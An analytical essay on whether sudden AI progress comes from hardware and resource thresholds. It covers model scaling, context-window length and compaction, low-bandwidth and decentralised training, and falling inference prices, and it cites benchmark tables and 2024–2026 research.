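Delayed model scaling is a more plausible explanation for the jump seen in Mythos Preview than a resource threshold. A resource threshold would require an existing model, such as Opus 4.6, to have become much more useful when it got more memory or bandwidth, and none of the evidence suggests that this happened. Mythos Preview was probably larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and machines with large scale-up domains became available at about the right time. But the evidence that Anthropic had been waiting for those machines is only circumstantial, and better training could have produced a jump of this size.

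The facts that would most help settle this question are the total and active parameter counts of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the speed and cost of running Mythos Preview on eight-chip servers. If it ran there at an acceptable speed, the new machines were not essential, but if it was several times too slow for reinforcement learning, the case for hardware would be much stronger. If Anthropic had pretrained a larger model in 2025 and set it aside until new machines arrived, that would also be good evidence of a hardware delay.

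To separate the effect of size from that of training methods, someone would have to give a model the size of Opus 4.6 the same reinforcement learning as Mythos Preview and compare the two models' scores. Anthropic may already have results from a similar comparison. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks and training compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

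## Can a longer context window unlock abilities all at once?

Context length is easier to test than most resources because outsiders can give an unchanged model more or less text and compare the results, whereas they can't rerun Mythos Preview on older machines. Context length has also grown suddenly. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to 1 million tokens, compared with 32,000 for the first Gemini models two months earlier. Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote in *Our next-generation model* that longer windows would enable "entirely new capabilities".

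### What a longer context costs

To process a token, each layer of a model compares it with every earlier token, a step called attention. Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the average number of comparisons per token, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the length.

The KV cache grows only in proportion to length. For every token it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of several parallel "heads" per layer. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size:

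cache per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes of KV cache. A context of 131,072 tokens takes 42.9 GB, which *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) puts at about 31% of the memory needed for the model's weights.

The table applies this formula to an H100 server with 640 GB of memory, of which the weights take up 140 GB. The last column compares the computation for attention with all the other computation needed to read a text of that length, using Singh's count of operations.

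| Context (tokens) | KV cache | Conversations that fit | Attention work ÷ other work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 186 | 0.08 |
| 131,072 | 42.9 GB | 11 | 1.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 344 GB | 1 | 9.8 |

Cost rises steeply with context length but without a sudden jump, until the server can't fit even one conversation. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running three recent open models on H100 chips. Each generated token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window.

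### Longer contexts on the same hardware

Early attention software stored the full table of comparisons between tokens, so its memory use also grew with the square of the context length. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes a program that works through the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. It produces the same results, and the amount of calculation still grows with the square of the length, but memory use no longer does. A small GPT-2 model ran 30% faster using this program with a 4,000-token context than using an older optimised program with a 1,000-token context.

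Other methods shrink the cache. In the original attention design, each of Llama 3 70B's 64 heads would have its own keys and values. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the cache for 128,000 tokens would then take 336 GB. Llama 3 instead uses grouped-query attention, in which eight heads share one set of keys and values, and this cuts the cache to 42 GB. *GQA* (2023), which introduced the method, shows that developers can convert a finished model by averaging the weights that produce the keys and values and then training the model a little more.

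DeepSeek compresses the keys and values themselves, which makes DeepSeek-V3's cache 57 times smaller than one with separate keys and values for every head. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that also merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, read only selected entries (sparse attention). At 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the calculation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that shares cached data between layers and stores its main cache at 4 bits per number.

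Grouping alone saved as much cache memory as an eightfold increase in hardware would have provided. A forecast of context length based only on the memory in each chip would have left out this saving. But Singh warns that when software saves memory by permanently discarding cached tokens that seem unimportant, tasks that depend on arbitrary earlier details can fail abruptly once it has discarded too many of them.

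### Learning a language from a book

Google demonstrated the new window with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar manual, learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same material. Google's *What is a long context window?* adds that the model could not do this without the manual. This looks like an entry threshold, since a window too small cannot hold the manual.

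*MiniMax-01* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares several models on this task with no book, half the book (about 81,000 tokens) and the whole book (about 133,000). Models given half or all of the book also got 375 translated examples. Translations into Kalamang are scored out of 100 by how closely their characters match those of a correct translation.

| Model | No book | Half the book | Whole book |
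| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

The first half of the book produced nearly all the improvement. GPT-4o's window was slightly too small for the whole book, but with half the book it scored as well as Gemini. Two of the four models given the whole book did no better than with half. But no model was tested with between zero and 81,000 tokens of the book, so these scores do not show how much text a model needs.

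Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, answered that by separating the book's example sentences and word lists from its explanations of grammar and giving each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of the model. Their scores also account for word order, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Material in the context | Approximate tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
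| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Five matching examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's examples and word lists | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

About 800 tokens of well-chosen examples worked better than the whole book for translation into Kalamang and almost as well for translation into English. Scores depended on how many of the test's words appeared in the context, and had no significant relationship with the context's length. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model could use the grammatical explanations for translation. A small translation model they trained on the book's examples got results close to those of Gemini given the whole book.

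The ability did appear suddenly, but it came from having the right examples, which would have fitted in the first Gemini's context window. With the long window, people no longer had to build software to select the examples. That could cause a deployment jump, because far more people can upload a book than can build a search system.

### Learning from thousands of examples

A long window can also hold hundreds or thousands of solved examples of a task. Giving a model that many examples is called many-shot in-context learning. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using five datasets of short texts to sort into categories. The models they tested included versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and windows of different sizes. For the version with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average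 of 36.8 percentage points. Accuracy rose gradually on nearly every dataset, and on some it kept rising past 2,000 examples.

Here too, choosing which examples to include made most of the extra length unnecessary. One of the datasets contains bank customers' questions, which the model has to sort into 77 types.

| Examples | Best accuracy, 4,000-token window | Best accuracy, 80,000-token window |
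| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 56% | 88% |
| Chosen for similarity to the question | 93% | 94% |

Larger models may have less to gain from so many examples. When Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on another dataset, accuracy levelled off fairly early. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that going from 8 to 512 examples improved o3-mini's accuracy by only about 1.8% and GPT-5-mini's by about 4.7%, but a model trained specifically to learn from many examples gained over 15% and kept improving up to 1,024 examples.

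Some models eventually get worse as more material is added to their context. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) gave two small models up to 1 million tokens of material for translating Javanese and Sundanese. Most of the benefit came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality then fell somewhere in the second half of the window, in a few cases to below what the model achieved with no examples. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with high-quality examples.

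### How much of the window models can use

Companies advertise the most text a model can accept, but the length at which it still works well is often shorter. RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding hidden facts and tracking the value of a variable, measures the difference. *MiniMax-01* gives these scores out of 100:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
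| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 92 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 86 | 71 | – |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

Long inputs can hurt a model's performance even when it can find the relevant passages. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed and the input was well within the advertised limit. Asking a model to repeat the relevant passages before solving the problem helped, because it turned a long task into a short one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the gap between advertised and usable context length to the positions that training texts cover, the way models represent position, and attention itself.

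The gap remained in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores at 1 million tokens on MRCR, which tests retrieval from a long context, and on CorpusQA, which is closer to real document analysis.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

All four rows use the same context length, so the differences come from the models and how they work. Letting V4-Pro reason before answering nearly doubled both of its scores. Its MRCR scores were stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined.

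Advertised windows have not grown much since Google's announcement. Belcak and colleagues list eight recent models with windows of 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. AI agents learned to do far longer tasks over the same period, so growth in the largest windows cannot explain most of that progress.

### Do long tasks need long windows?

An agent's actions and their results accumulate in its context window and eventually fill it. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends doing this long before the window is full, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

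Belcak and colleagues tested whether agents need more than that. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six sets of long tasks, first with the full history and then with total limits of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. In a more extreme version, the model wrote a new summary after every single action. These are the percentages of tasks completed on two of the benchmarks, one for fixing software and one for working at a computer's command line:

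| Model and benchmark | Full history | Summary after every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 84.3 |

This is good evidence that current models can do these tasks in small windows, but many of the tasks were not very long. With the full history, the context needed for the median task on these two benchmarks peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, though the longest tasks needed 130,000 to 200,000.

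The same researchers saved long documents as files that the model could search and read in parts, instead of placing the whole text in the context. Across seven benchmarks, the change in score ranged from a 0.4-point drop to a 40-point gain. The large gains probably came from the search tools and extra steps as well as the shorter context, but the small window did little harm.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used much longer tasks, such as reproducing the results of a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied when the agent had to summarise, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on the research-paper tasks when it summarised at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

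That is the closest thing to a resource threshold for an unchanged model in these experiments. The result comes from two attempts at each of three papers, and the same model showed no clear effect when rebuilding programs. Saving the full history to a file did not help, and the model's score on the papers fell further, to about 0.24. But the newer models did equally well at every setting, so better models seem able to manage with less context.

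Other evidence suggests that summaries still lose a lot. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed, replaced the history with a summary partway through, and tested whether a model could still finish. Claude Opus 5 finished 68.5% of the time, and the average for twelve models was 56.7%. Some of the failures would presumably have happened even with the full history, since agents don't succeed every time.

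Training can reduce the loss. *RECAP* (2026) describes an agent trained to work from summaries with a window of 32,000 tokens. With the total number of tokens held at 128,000, it scored between 60% and 63% on a test of online research with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. An agent trained with a 128,000-token window and no summaries did well with the full window but considerably worse with short ones. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *CompactionRL* that similar training added about 5 to 7 points to two models' scores on coding tasks, and developers used the method for GLM-5.2. An agent may therefore appear to need a long window only because it was not trained with a short one.

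Subagents are another substitute for a longer context window. Each works on part of a task in its own context and reports back to the main agent. There is less evidence for them on long tasks than for summaries or files. Salle and colleagues left subagents for future work, but they cite an earlier study in which a model that used code to inspect a long input and called itself on parts of it outperformed an agent that relied on summaries.

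### Where a minimum length matters

Context length can be a threshold for doing a task at all when the task depends on details spread across a long input and the model has no way to look back at them. Path-X, one of the tests in *FlashAttention*, comes close to this. The model receives a picture as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and has to decide whether a line connects two points. A model using FlashAttention got 61.4% right, where guessing would get 50%, and the other Transformers in the comparison failed. Some of those were designed to process long inputs efficiently, so fitting the picture in was not enough. The model that passed the threshold gained only a weak and very narrow ability.

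Long reasoning also needs a minimum amount of room in the context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.5 can write up to 96,000 tokens while solving one competition mathematics problem. With a window of a few thousand tokens, it would have to stop and summarise many times. A badly timed summary can lose useful information, and in one example it erased four facts the agent had already verified. No experiment here shows how quickly performance would fall as the window shrank.

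Tools can remove some thresholds. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of any particular toss. A summary of limited size will eventually lose some results, but a file containing every result solves the problem. The same applies to most coding work, because the agent can reread the files it has written.

A user's instructions are harder to recover, since they often exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found that, of three rules against cheating, about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A longer window delays this loss by reducing the number of summaries, so its benefit is gradual.

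For translation, classification, document search and most agent tasks tested so far, a longer context window helps gradually once the model has room for the relevant material and its own working. With a summary after every action, the median software or command-line task needed only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens at once. The first Gemini models already had windows several times that size, but models in 2023 were much worse at deciding what to keep. If there was a threshold for these tasks, models probably fell short of it because they lacked the skill to work within a small window.

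## Can faster links between machines change what can be trained, and by whom?

Links inside a rack affect how fast a trained model runs. Training a large model takes many racks and sometimes several sites, so it also depends on the slower links between them.

### Why copies of a model exchange updates

Developers usually spread training over many machines by giving each group of accelerators its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. At each step, every group computes a slightly different change to the weights. The groups exchange these changes and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. Without the exchange, a developer with 100 groups would end up with 100 different models, each trained on a hundredth of the text.

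The chips can send updates while they compute. If the two overlap fully, the slower one sets the pace:

step time ≈ the larger of computing time and exchange time

At 16 bits per parameter, the updates for a model with 10 billion parameters come to 20 GB per step. The table shows total training time relative to a run with no delays, assuming that each step takes 10 seconds of computing. In the last column, the chips stop and wait during each exchange of updates.

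| Link | Time per exchange | Training time, exchanging every step | Training time, exchanging every 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 GB/s (400 Gbit/s) | 0.4 seconds | 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 Gbit/s | 10 seconds | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 16 | 1.03 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1,600 seconds | 160 | 1.32 |

If the machines exchange data at every step, training speeds up in proportion to link speed until the link reaches 16 Gbit/s. At that point computing and exchanging each take 10 seconds, and a faster link makes no further difference. Gradual improvements in the link therefore never make training suddenly faster.

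Real exchanges take about twice as long as this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that to average one number across many machines, each machine has to receive about two numbers. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the two times are then:

computing time = 6 × parameters × tokens per copy ÷ calculation speed

exchange time = 4 bytes × parameters ÷ bandwidth

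When the two are equal, the number of parameters cancels out:

tokens per copy = 2 × calculation speed ÷ (3 × bandwidth)

An H100 chip running at about 40% of its top speed does roughly 400 trillion calculations a second. With a 50 GB/s link, it can exchange data with other machines while it computes, without having to wait, if its copy of the model processes at least 5,300 tokens per step. With a 1 Gbit/s link, it needs over 2 million tokens per step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 Mbit/s would take 5,000 years.

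### Exchanging less often

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained copies of a model separately, in rounds of many steps. After each round, it averaged the copies' changes and used the average to update a shared model. With eight copies, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

The original method still sends the whole model in one burst. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends one part at a time, at 4 bits per number, while training continues. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also removed the need for every site to wait for the slowest. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using eight copies of the model. The result averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and the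 training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a real test across four US regions, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

Using more copies can make the model worse. Epoch AI estimates, from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), that going from one copy to eight hurts the model as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, training with 10,000 copies would take about six times the compute of ordinary training to produce an equally good model.

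The penalty may be smaller with the newer method. In tests by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a model trained with about 20 times as much compute as another scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a 1.5-fold difference in compute would change the score by about 1.4 points, but the gap with eight copies was only 0.3 points, which is within the normal variation between their runs. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier study found a version of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) had each copy swap small parts of its weights with a few others, which limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

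Links between sites may not need to be very reliable. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training at four sites and found that missing 2% of exchanges did little harm, but the model had only 22,000 parameters.

### Training over the internet

Several groups have used such methods to train models on machines belonging to many owners. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run up to March 2026. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators. They repeatedly computed for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, spent 8.3 minutes on exchanges for every 38 minutes of computing, though its model was only a seventh as large.

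Most of the improvement came from compression. Participants sent only one in every 64 numbers, using 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so an update for all 72 billion parameters was about 2 GB.

Lidin and colleagues give the 70-second figure for links of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, but those links seem too slow for it. Each participant had to download nearly 40 GB of updates from as many as 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The figures would fit better if those speeds applied to each of a participant's eight accelerators, for a total of about 4 Gbit/s, which a data centre can easily provide but most homes can't.

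The table gives scores on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the best continuation of a passage.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
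| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 Diamond | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as the two models trained on ordinary clusters. This is weak evidence about the training method, because the models also differed in their data and in other ways. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it still left Covenant-72B far behind the best models of 2026. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, despite being much larger than INTELLECT-1.

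The Pluralis-8B run is a better comparison. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Its loss stayed close to that of a reference run on machines in one place. The system was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster, measured by tokens processed relative to available computing power.

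Most home graphics cards can't hold a whole model during training, so each machine held only some of the layers. Data therefore had to cross the internet in the middle of every training step, and the researchers compressed it about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

### Limits on very large runs

A company with its own data centres has much faster links, but adding chips eventually creates the same problem. Using more than a certain amount of text in each training step brings little improvement. To finish a larger run in the same time, the company has to divide that amount among more copies of the model, so each copy processes fewer tokens per step and has less time to exchange data with the others while it computes.

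Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month run on H100 chips, the chips start to spend much more time waiting at about 10^28 operations, which would take around 3 million H100s. Special high-bandwidth links available in 2024 could raise this threshold to about 10^30. Above about 10^31, delays make it impossible to finish a run in three months, however many chips the company adds, because each step has to wait for the one before, each layer has to wait for the previous layer, and signals take time to travel between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives 2 × 10^28 for the first threshold and 2 × 10^31 for the last.

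Nesov estimates the training compute available in 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about an eighth of the lowest limit. At recent growth rates of four to five times a year, the largest runs would pass 10^28 in about 2028. The limit has probably risen since 2024, because newer racks connect more chips with fast links. Developers could also raise it by finding ways to use more text per step, or by building models with fewer but wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect both to be difficult.

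### Has bandwidth caused a jump in the best models?

There is no clear case of a frontier model improving suddenly because of faster links between racks or sites. If the calculated limits are roughly right, ordinary data-centre networks have been good enough for the largest runs so far. Any improvement from faster links would come from scaling, because they would allow larger training runs.

The main reason to connect distant sites is a shortage of power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

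Connecting sites could still produce a step. If a company with ten equal sites, each training its own model, switched to using them all for one run, its largest run would grow tenfold at once. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, that equals about 17 months of growth. This would matter a great deal to competitors, but it is far below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. The step also might not need faster links, since Google DeepMind's test used speeds that many data centres already have.

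### Could many more people suddenly train large models?

Low-communication methods now let owners of a few accelerators, or even one graphics card, help train a model that none of them could train alone in a reasonable time.

But even the largest of these projects are still small. Twenty participants with eight accelerators each have 160 in total, slightly more than two of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks contain. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/2,700 of Nesov's figure for 2026.

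Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. But recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, described 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, roughly the same rate as for frontier models.

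Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit these projects soon, and that finding enough computing power will be harder. It estimates how large the projects could grow by looking at two older networks. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training used. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin pays its participants, and so did the Covenant-72B project. A sudden increase in the number of people who can train large models would therefore probably depend more on offering participants attractive payments than on faster connections.

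Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across machines, because they can generate attempts at problems separately and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Such a project needs less compute when it starts from a strong model that someone else has released.

Even projects well behind the frontier could make regulation harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to only a few organisations, which makes them useful for governing AI. A government that monitors only those sites could miss a model trained by thousands of small contributors.

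## What changes when a capable model becomes cheap to run?

Few people will ever train a large model, but many will run one if it costs less than the work it saves. The economic historian Paul David analysed a similar decision in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. American farmers could buy reapers from the 1830s, but few in the Midwest did so until the 1850s. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, while the wages it saved depended on how much grain the farmer grew. Buying one therefore paid when:

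acres of grain × wages saved per acre > yearly cost of the reaper

David estimated that a farmer needed about 46 acres of grain to make buying a reaper worthwhile around 1850, but only about 35 a few years later, because reapers had become cheaper relative to harvest wages. Another economic historian, Alan Olmstead, later objected that farmers often shared or hired reapers, so a small farm didn't have to pay for a whole one. Most AI users also rent, paying for a model by the token or by the month.

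### One threshold or many

How suddenly people adopt a technology depends on how much their thresholds for adopting it differ. Suppose people use a model for a task as soon as its price falls below the value of the task. The price starts at $1,000 per task and falls tenfold a year. The table shows the share of tasks for which the model is worth using, under three assumptions about what the tasks are worth.

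| Year | Price per task | Every task worth $20 | Values spread evenly from $0.10 to $1,000 | Values clustered around $10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | $100 | 0% | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | $10 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | $1 | 100% | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | $0.10 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

(The even spread is on a logarithmic scale. In the last column, values follow a bell curve on that scale, with about 95% of them between 10 cents and $1,000.)

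If every task has the same value, use of the model jumps from none of them to all of them after about 20 months. If values cluster around $10, use follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Crossing the whole range takes four years because the price has to fall by a factor of 10,000.

Tasks within one occupation probably differ much less in value. If the most valuable ones are worth five times as much per hour as the least valuable, a price that falls tenfold a year drops from the highest value to the lowest in about eight months. A large employer can also make adoption more sudden by approving a tool for all its staff at once, though other employers will do so at other times.

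The table shows shares of a fixed set of tasks, but there may be far more low-value tasks than high-value ones. If the price falls tenfold each year and each fall makes ten times as many tasks worthwhile, use grows steadily by tenfold a year, without a jump, while total spending stays the same.

### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly the lowest price of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, crossing the range in the table would take about 3.6 years.

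The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, or roughly 80-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score at an average cost of 30 cents per question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for four hundredths of a cent per question.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold fall takes about six months at the initial rate and 18 months at the later one. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors match it.

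Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Cost per token can mislead, because a newer model may cost more per token but need far fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares what two models needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year.

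These are prices, and a company can lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit or a bigger loss, even if the model costs as much to run as before. Benchmarks also leave out much of what businesses pay for, such as checking the answers. The evidence for a rapid fall is strong, but 13-fold is a rough figure.

### Do the newest agents cost as much as people?

These falling prices may not help someone who wants the newest abilities, because companies often get better results from larger models and more tokens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tries to measure this with an hourly cost. He divides the cost of using an agent for a task at its 50% time horizon by the time a person would need for the same task.

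METR published a chart of the time horizon each model reaches as spending rises. Ord read the following figures from it and compared them with a human software engineer's rate of $120 an hour.

| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Ord concludes that the hourly costs of some models are close to human wages and probably rising as time horizons grow. If so, METR's trend shows what models can do before it is affordable, and practical use will fall further behind. He calls the evidence moderate. METR based its cost estimates for the OpenAI models on the costs of an older one, o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. He also had data on only a few models and did not plot their costs against their release dates.

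Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view, and a more detailed analysis of METR's data explains why. The main objection is that Ord divides a spending limit by a time horizon. In METR's chart, a model has the same spending limit on every task, and unfinished attempts count as failures. A higher limit lets the model finish a few very long tasks, which raises its time horizon, but most tasks cost much less than the limit. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but the median cost when it completed a task of that length was $1.29.

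By this measure, successful attempts at tasks near a model's 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same work, and this share has not risen as models have improved. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis included only tasks that a model completed for less than 1/32 of the human cost.

The reply is more convincing than Ord's estimate because it uses the costs of individual attempts. It may still understate the cost of agents, since models probably succeed more often on tasks that need few tokens. Half of all attempts fail at the 50% horizon. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would raise the figure to about 6%, which is still far below a wage.

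Even if Ord were right about the newest agents, falling prices would limit the delay. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can recreate the web interface of a complex economic model, at an initial cost of $50,000. If the work is worth $1,000 to a user and the price falls five- to tenfold a year, the user would wait 20 to 29 months. Running cost would then determine when the deployment jump came, but the ability would already exist.

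### When reliability matters more than price

Someone usually has to check an agent's work, and a person's time is expensive. If checking always catches failures, and the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, then:

cost per finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose that a task would take $100 of a programmer's time, an attempt costs $3 and checking it costs $20. (These numbers are invented.)

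| Price of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per finished task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3.00 | 20% | $115 |
| $0.30 | 20% | $102 |
| $3.00 | 50% | $46 |
| $0.30 | 50% | $41 |

At a success rate of 20%, the agent costs more than the programmer, even after a tenfold price cut. At 50%, it costs less than half as much as the programmer, even without the cut. The agent starts to save money at a success rate of 23%, or just over 20% at the lower price. Once attempts are this cheap, further price cuts have little effect on when an agent becomes reliable enough to save money. An agent can cross that threshold quickly, because a small fall in errors per step greatly raises the success rate on long tasks.

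### The rise of coding agents

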